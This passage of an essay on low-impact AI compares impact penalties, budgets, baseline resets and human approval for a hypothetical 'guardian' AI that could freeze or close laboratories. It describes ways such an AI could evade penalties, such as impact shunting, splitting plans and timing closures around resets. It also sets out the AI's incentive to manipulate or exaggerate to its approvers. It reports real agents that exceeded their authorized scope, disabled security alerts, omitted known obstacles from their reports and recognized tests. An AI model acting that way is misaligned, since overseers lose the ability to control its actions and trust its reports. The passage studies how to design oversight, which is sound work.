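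*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proves that a "distance-impact penalty" depends only on the AI's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the penalty at each step is γ times the new distance from the baseline, minus the old distance. Over T steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀ times the final distance. In grid worlds, the penalty prevented side effects and still let agents complete their tasks.

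Penalizing only the final state suits a guardian much less well. The guardian could close every laboratory for decades and avoid any penalty by reopening them all just before its mandate ends. If the mandate has no end, even a permanent closure incurs almost no penalty. At γ = 0.95, the total penalty for a closure still in force after 100 years is about 0.6.

### Budgets and resets

A cumulative budget limits the total impact over a fixed period. *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the impact of making one paperclip as the unit, and designers choose how many units the AI may use in a period called an epoch. The task reward can't exceed 1, and the scaled penalty reaches 1 when the budget runs out. Any plan that goes over the budget therefore scores worse than doing nothing.

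Past penalties must still count when the AI replans. Turner describes an AI that never plans to press a button more than five times. If it drops the old penalties whenever it replans, and is unlucky each time, it may keep pressing indefinitely. His fix adds past penalties to every plan that involves any further action.

A guardian that faces one threat a year needs a budget of 100 to carry out ten freezes in a ten-year epoch, and that is also enough for the permanent closure. A budget of 90 rules out the closure, but the guardian then can't respond to the tenth threat. Designers who start with a small budget and raise it slowly rely on catastrophic plans having much more impact than useful ones. The closure has ten times the impact of one freeze, but the same impact as the ten freezes needed over the epoch.

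Shortening the epoch to five years, with a budget of 50, allows five freezes but no closure. But after several years without intervening, the guardian could close half the laboratories just before the budget resets and the other half just after. It could also build a device that closes them after the epoch ends, which Turner calls "impact shunting". To prevent this, Turner proposes heavily penalizing any act that doesn't make the AI's own goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would. This check seems weak for a guardian, because control over laboratories and their staff does make catastrophes easier to prevent.

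When the AI's actions are too coarse for this check, Turner would have it fall back on the plan that an AI without a penalty would follow, and stop when the plan becomes too impactful. In the example, that plan is the worldwide closure, so the guardian would close laboratories until its impact budget ran out.

Designers could also reset the baseline instead of a budget. If the penalty recurs every year but the baseline resets every R years, the closure adds 100 a year until the first reset and nothing afterwards. It then has the lower total penalty when

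γᴿ is above 0.9

If the baseline resets every year, the threshold for γ is 0.9, as if each act counted once. Resetting every ten years raises the threshold to about 0.99, and every fifty years to about 0.998. If the baseline reset at each task reward, as Krakovna has suggested, it would reset every year for a guardian rewarded for each averted outbreak, which most favours the closure. Longer intervals discourage the closure but leave more time for drift and for undoing the rescue.

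### One disruption or permanent supervision

Under the closure, people lose every such laboratory at once, including those working on vaccines. The loss is easy to see, and afterwards the guardian needs little continuing power over anyone unless people try to reopen the laboratories. Under the yearly freezes, nearly all research continues, but the guardian has to keep its sensors and its access to every lock. A laboratory that the guardian watches but never freezes may be physically almost the same as it would be without the guardian, so a penalty that compares physical states could miss most of the effect of supervision on the staff.

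The freezes also protect people less well than the closure. If the freezes work 90% of the time, one outbreak gets through every ten years on average, and the chance of a decade without an outbreak is about 35%. If the closure prevents 99% of each year's releases, that chance is about 90%. A penalty that always favours small acts therefore exposes people to far more outbreaks, unless designers improve the freezes.

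The freezes do let people respond if the situation changes. If a vaccine ended the threats after the sixth freeze, people could stop there, and the total impact would be 60. Under the closure, the laboratory that would have developed the vaccine might no longer exist.

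## Human authorization instead of a learned penalty

Under every penalty described so far, the guardian chooses its own response. Alternatively, it could act freely below some threshold of impact and propose anything larger to people, who would decide. If the threshold in the laboratory example is 5 (another invented number), the guardian may warn the authorities on its own but needs permission to freeze the one laboratory or close them all. People could then consider facts that no formula contains, such as which laboratory is close to finishing a vaccine.

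### Three kinds of permission

People can approve each action when the guardian proposes it. The approver sees the actual laboratory, the evidence and the proposed means, so this kind of permission suits unusual plans best, but it is also the slowest. Lending the guardian a capability for each operation works in much the same way, except that the guardian can't act at all without the loan.

People can also approve a class of actions in advance. A legislature might let the guardian lock any single laboratory for up to a week once two independent tests have flagged it. The guardian could then act within seconds, and people could debate the rule in public without naming a target. But the legislature never sees the individual case, so the wording of the rule alone determines which actions are allowed, as with an entry on a whitelist.

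*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a class of rules that require no description of the world. Osogami argues that developers can exclude individually harmful actions, so the danger lies in long sequences of optimized actions. In the simplest version, an agent may act alone for T steps if people know that every sequence of up to T − 1 steps has a very low risk.

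Learning this from experience would take about 270,000 runs if the limit rose from 10 steps to 100, one step at a time. Each increase would need about 3,000 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the risk per run is below one in 1,000. The rule also suits a guardian poorly, because watching for threats takes thousands of harmless steps, while a single command might close every laboratory unless the designers leave that command out.

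With emergency powers, the guardian acts first and people review the action afterwards. This is reasonable for a freeze, which people can lift, but much less so for burning the building down. The review also has to matter to the guardian. Suppose inspectors can find out afterwards whether the threat was real, and the guardian loses F from its score for a needless freeze. If p is the probability that the threat is real, and the guardian pays no other penalty, it prefers freezing to warning when

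60p > F × (1 − p)

If F is 10, p has to be above 14%, and if F is 60, p has to be above 50%. The reviewers therefore set the standard of evidence by choosing the size of the sanction, although they never see a case beforehand.

### Deciding what to ask about

A threshold for authorization still requires a way to measure impact, but the measure doesn't have to separate good consequences from bad ones. Even if nobody finds a rule that does so without relying on human values, the AI could list a plan's large effects in order of size and show the list to the operators. This works as long as the list includes every effect that people would consider large.

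For the freeze, the list would start with the averted outbreak, which the operators would accept at a glance, followed by the locked laboratory. Counting the averted outbreak towards a penalty stopped the guardian from acting at all, but here it only adds an item to the list. For the global closure, the closed laboratories would appear just below the averted outbreak, and the operators could refuse.

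Designers can also make a filter oversensitive, because if it rates an effect too high, people only have to answer an unnecessary question. An oversensitive penalty would paralyse the guardian. However, a filter shares some of the penalty's faults. A measure that gives every act the maximum score can't be used to rank them. The guardian could also stay below the threshold by splitting a plan into small steps, so the filter has to keep a running total.

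Osogami questions a more basic assumption of impact measures, that an AI can observe the state of the world. This assumption limits them to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, whereas an agent can always observe its own actions. A guardian's filter would miss any effect that its model of the world leaves out.

Under another proposal, the AI stops whenever its task conflicts with its low-impact objective and reports the side effect that blocks the task. If the supervisor accepts the side effect, they rewrite the task to include it. A critic replied that almost every decision involves some conflict, if only because doing one thing means not doing another, so the supervisor would end up making nearly every decision. The supervisor might also fail to understand the plan.

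The proposer then suggested that the AI learn from the supervisor's answers and act alone once it could predict the next one confidently enough. The critic doubted that anyone could set the required confidence level, because confidence depends on how many options there are. For example, the guardian might be 90% sure that officials would want a freeze but know ten equally good ways to carry it out. It would give each way only a 9% chance of being the officials' choice, so it would never act alone if the required level were 80%.

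Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh developed an early method for choosing questions, "minimax-regret querying", which Krakovna and colleagues cite in their 2018 paper. The AI represents the world as a set of features and asks a person which ones it may change. Regret is how much less the AI achieves than it could have if it had known all the answers. The AI picks the question that minimizes the largest possible regret.

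Suppose the guardian can ask permission either to lock the laboratory's doors or to cut the district's power, and may not change anything without permission. Locking the doors would stop the release 90% of the time, cutting the power 80% and issuing a warning 30%. If it asks about the doors, the worst case is that people refuse but would have allowed the power cut. The guardian can then only issue a warning, so its regret is 50 percentage points. If it asks about the power, the worst-case regret is 60 points, so it asks about the doors. It would do so even if people almost always refused to let it lock them, because the method minimizes worst-case regret regardless of how likely each answer is.

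### Christiano and Yudkowsky on learned objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could learn what people would object to. Yudkowsky favoured looking for a general concept of low impact because he worried that an AI couldn't reliably learn the whole category of effects to avoid, which is complicated and depends on human values. Christiano proposed an AI that avoids a change if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call it problematic. If the AI predicted badly, it would be unsure about many changes and could treat them cautiously.

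Christiano argued that this should work at least as well as a hand-made impact measure. Suppose the AI can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will predict importance at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. The AI can therefore do at least as well as one that was taught a measure of big changes and used it to avoid or flag them. He added that learned concepts have a better track record than hand-made ones and fit existing systems more easily, and that low impact seems unlikely to have a clean definition.

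Yudkowsky answered that predictions learned from labelled examples may not generalize. The AI might learn a peculiar version of the concept that fails once it has new options, much as the right pattern of static can fool a neural network. If designers understood the core of low impact, they could be more confident about what the AI had learned. He also expected the first powerful systems to be limited, with designers who would not want to make them so intelligent that all this learning could be taken for granted.

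They disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano agreed that it is worth studying what kind of impact measure an AI would learn and how well it would generalize. He had in mind generalization from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose cleverer plans might be optimized to look low-impact.

That change is a serious problem for his argument. The argument concerns how good the predictions are on average, but a planner doesn't pick plans at random. Suppose the guardian wrongly accepts one objectionable plan in 1,000 and considers 10,000 objectionable plans. About ten of them will look acceptable, and if drastic plans tend to work better, the guardian will probably choose one of the ten.

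### How many questions people can answer

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check enough. He imagined ten checkers who can together do 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. They would miss a catastrophic act that the AI ranked 1,000th on its list of things that might be wrong. He expected that any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters would also flag a huge number of harmless acts.

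If the guardian flags 1,000 big changes a day, ten of them are important by Christiano's 1% figure. If the ranking is no better than chance, the checkers look at 440 changes and on average miss more than half of the important ones.

The quality of the checks also falls as requests increase. Suppose a detailed check catches 90% of bad requests and a quick one catches 20% (invented figures). The checkers catch 90% of the bad requests at 40 requests a day, 26% at 440 and 12% at 1,000. At 1,000, doubling the number of checkers would raise the rate to 23%, while a filter that put every bad request among the top 40 would raise it to 90%.

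Habit makes this worse. If 999 requests in 1,000 deserve approval, an official who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and her employers can't tell from her record that she has stopped reading the requests. They could test her by mixing in fake requests she should refuse, but reviewing those also takes up her time.

### Speed and secrecy

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 gives some idea of how long a human decision can take. An agent got around its network restrictions during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

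Suppose approval for a freeze takes two and a half hours. If a release is equally likely at any time in the next 24 hours, about a tenth of releases happen before approval arrives, and the freeze's success rate falls from 90% to 81%. If the window is five hours instead, the rate falls to 45%, which is still better than a warning. Approval might also take longer than it did at OpenAI, because OpenAI was stopping its own process.

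The guardian can keep working while it waits for authorization. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a tool that lets an agent ask a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. A guardian could send its warning and prepare the freeze while officials considered the request.

The designers also have to decide how the guardian should treat a request that officials don't answer. If silence counts as refusal, an attacker can block the freeze by jamming the officials' phones. Counting it as consent gives the guardian an incentive to send requests when the officials are likely to be asleep.

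Every approver could leak the plan. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, a panel of five leaks about 5% of the time and a group of fifty about 40%. A leak could lead the attacker to release the pathogen early. Smaller panels are therefore safer for the operation, but they have fewer people to notice a bad request. Approving a rule in advance largely avoids this trade-off, because the rule can be public without revealing its next target.

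### Influence on the approver

A guardian that needs approval has a reason to influence whoever gives it. Permission to freeze raises its expected reward from 30 to 90, so each percentage point it adds to the chance of approval raises its expected reward by 0.6. It could exaggerate the danger, leave out the harm to the laboratory or pick the official most likely to agree. If approved effects are exempt from the penalty, the guardian gains even more by persuading people to approve too much.

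The procedure itself affects what the guardian requests. Without a penalty, and if refusals have no consequences, it does best by asking to close every laboratory first and requesting the freeze only if people refuse. The officials may then see the freeze as a compromise and examine it less carefully than they should. Suppose instead that it can make only one request, and must fall back on a warning if people refuse. If they would certainly approve a freeze, and would approve the closure with probability a, the guardian asks for the closure only when

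99a + 30 × (1 − a) > 90

so a must be above 87%. Allowing a single request makes the guardian more moderate, but a mistaken refusal then leaves only the warning.

A second system, with its own sensors and no stake in the guardian's success, could also present officials with the case against each request. Like the independent forecasters discussed earlier, it might still make the same mistakes as the guardian.

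### Who may consent for the people affected?

The people most affected by a freeze work in the laboratory, and the guardian can't ask them without warning the attacker. Patients waiting for the laboratory's vaccine may not know that the laboratory exists. Someone has to consent on their behalf, and that person's interests may differ from theirs.

Suppose an outbreak would harm only one country, which has 5% of the world's laboratories. Closing every laboratory in the world instead of freezing one gives that country 9 more units of expected protection. The closure also adds 90 units of impact, but only 4.5 of them fall on that country. Its government would approve the closure if it considered only its own citizens, although the world would lose far more than it gained.

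Requiring every affected government to agree would prevent this, but it would also block many justified actions. If 20 governments decide independently and each is 95% likely to approve, all of them will approve only 36% of the time. It might be more practical to let a government authorize a temporary freeze within its own territory and to require an agreement in advance for anything that crosses borders. Even then, the agreement would bind people whose governments do not represent them.

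### Whether current agents ask and stay within scope

Developers already have to decide when an agent should interrupt its user. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, recommends telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep going. The model should ask when the scope of the task changes a lot, when something blocks it, when the user has to make a decision, and before any irreversible or destructive action. This would mean fewer questions, but the model has to judge what is reversible.

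The guardian also has to understand which limits apply. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. It may have been trying to obey, so even a guardian that always respected refusals could fail in this way.

Tests of whether agents stay within their authorized scope have given mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the new model kept to its scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it was flagged for more serious misbehaviour roughly half as often. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

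The UK government's AI Security Institute found a less reassuring pattern in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions more often than earlier models. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. But the tests still seem closer to a guardian's work than ordinary coding is, because a guardian would face opponents and have forceful tools.

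OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise red flags* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. A guardian's designers would face the same difficulty, since a human's refusal to authorize an action is also an obstacle to the guardian's goal.

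Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. That safeguard works whether or not a model stays within its limits, but a guardian AI could protect very little without access to the outside world.

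*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. For a guardian, omitting known obstacles might be as harmful as exceeding its scope, because officials can't judge a request properly without knowing what might go wrong.

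A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still help to compare models. They are less useful for estimating how often a model would ignore a refusal during a real emergency.

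### Penalty, approval or both

In the laboratory example, designers could combine approval with a penalty. The guardian would use the penalty to choose what to request, and would need approval for any action with an impact above 5. Suppose it requests its highest-scoring option first and, if people refuse, requests the next one. A careful approver allows the freeze and refuses the closure.

| Penalty strength (invented numbers) | No approval needed | Careful approver | Approver who allows everything | Answer comes too late |
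|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Closes all | Freezes one | Closes all | Warns |
| λ = 0.05 | Closes all | Freezes one | Closes all | Warns |
| λ = 1 | Freezes one | Freezes one | Freezes one | Warns |
| λ = 10 | Warns | Warns | Warns | Warns |

If λ is too low, a careful approver prevents the closure. If λ is right, the guardian never asks for the closure, so a careless approver does no harm. Approval can't correct a λ that is too high, because the guardian doesn't request the freeze. The designers could make the guardian show its rejected options to people, who could then order the freeze themselves.

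The combination makes drastic action less likely but makes the guardian more likely to do too little. Suppose the designers set λ at 0.05 in 10% of cases, at 10 in another 10%, and at 1 in the rest. Suppose also that, independently of this, the approver allows everything 20% of the time and answers too late 20% of the time. The table also includes a version in which the guardian may use emergency powers to freeze one laboratory if no answer comes in time. The last column shows the expected reward minus the expected impact, with equal weight on each.

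| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Every laboratory closed | Release stopped | Reward minus impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 10% | 85% | 67 |
| Approval alone | 20% | 80% | 54 |
| Both | 2% | 73% | 64 |
| Approval with emergency freeze | 20% | 92% | 64 |
| Both with emergency freeze | 2% | 84% | 73 |

Adding approval to the penalty without an emergency freeze scores slightly worse than the penalty alone, because late answers prevent too many freezes. With the emergency freeze, the combination stops almost as many releases as the penalty alone and closes every laboratory a fifth as often. Every threat here is real, and the emergency power would look less attractive if many alarms were false.

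The 2% figure also depends on the two safeguards failing independently. A guardian that overrates a threat more than tenfold will request the closure even at λ = 1, and officials who see only its estimate may approve the request because of the same error. If the approver were careless in every case where the penalty was too weak, the chance of a global closure would be 10%, the same as with the penalty alone. The approver therefore needs a source of information that the guardian doesn't control.
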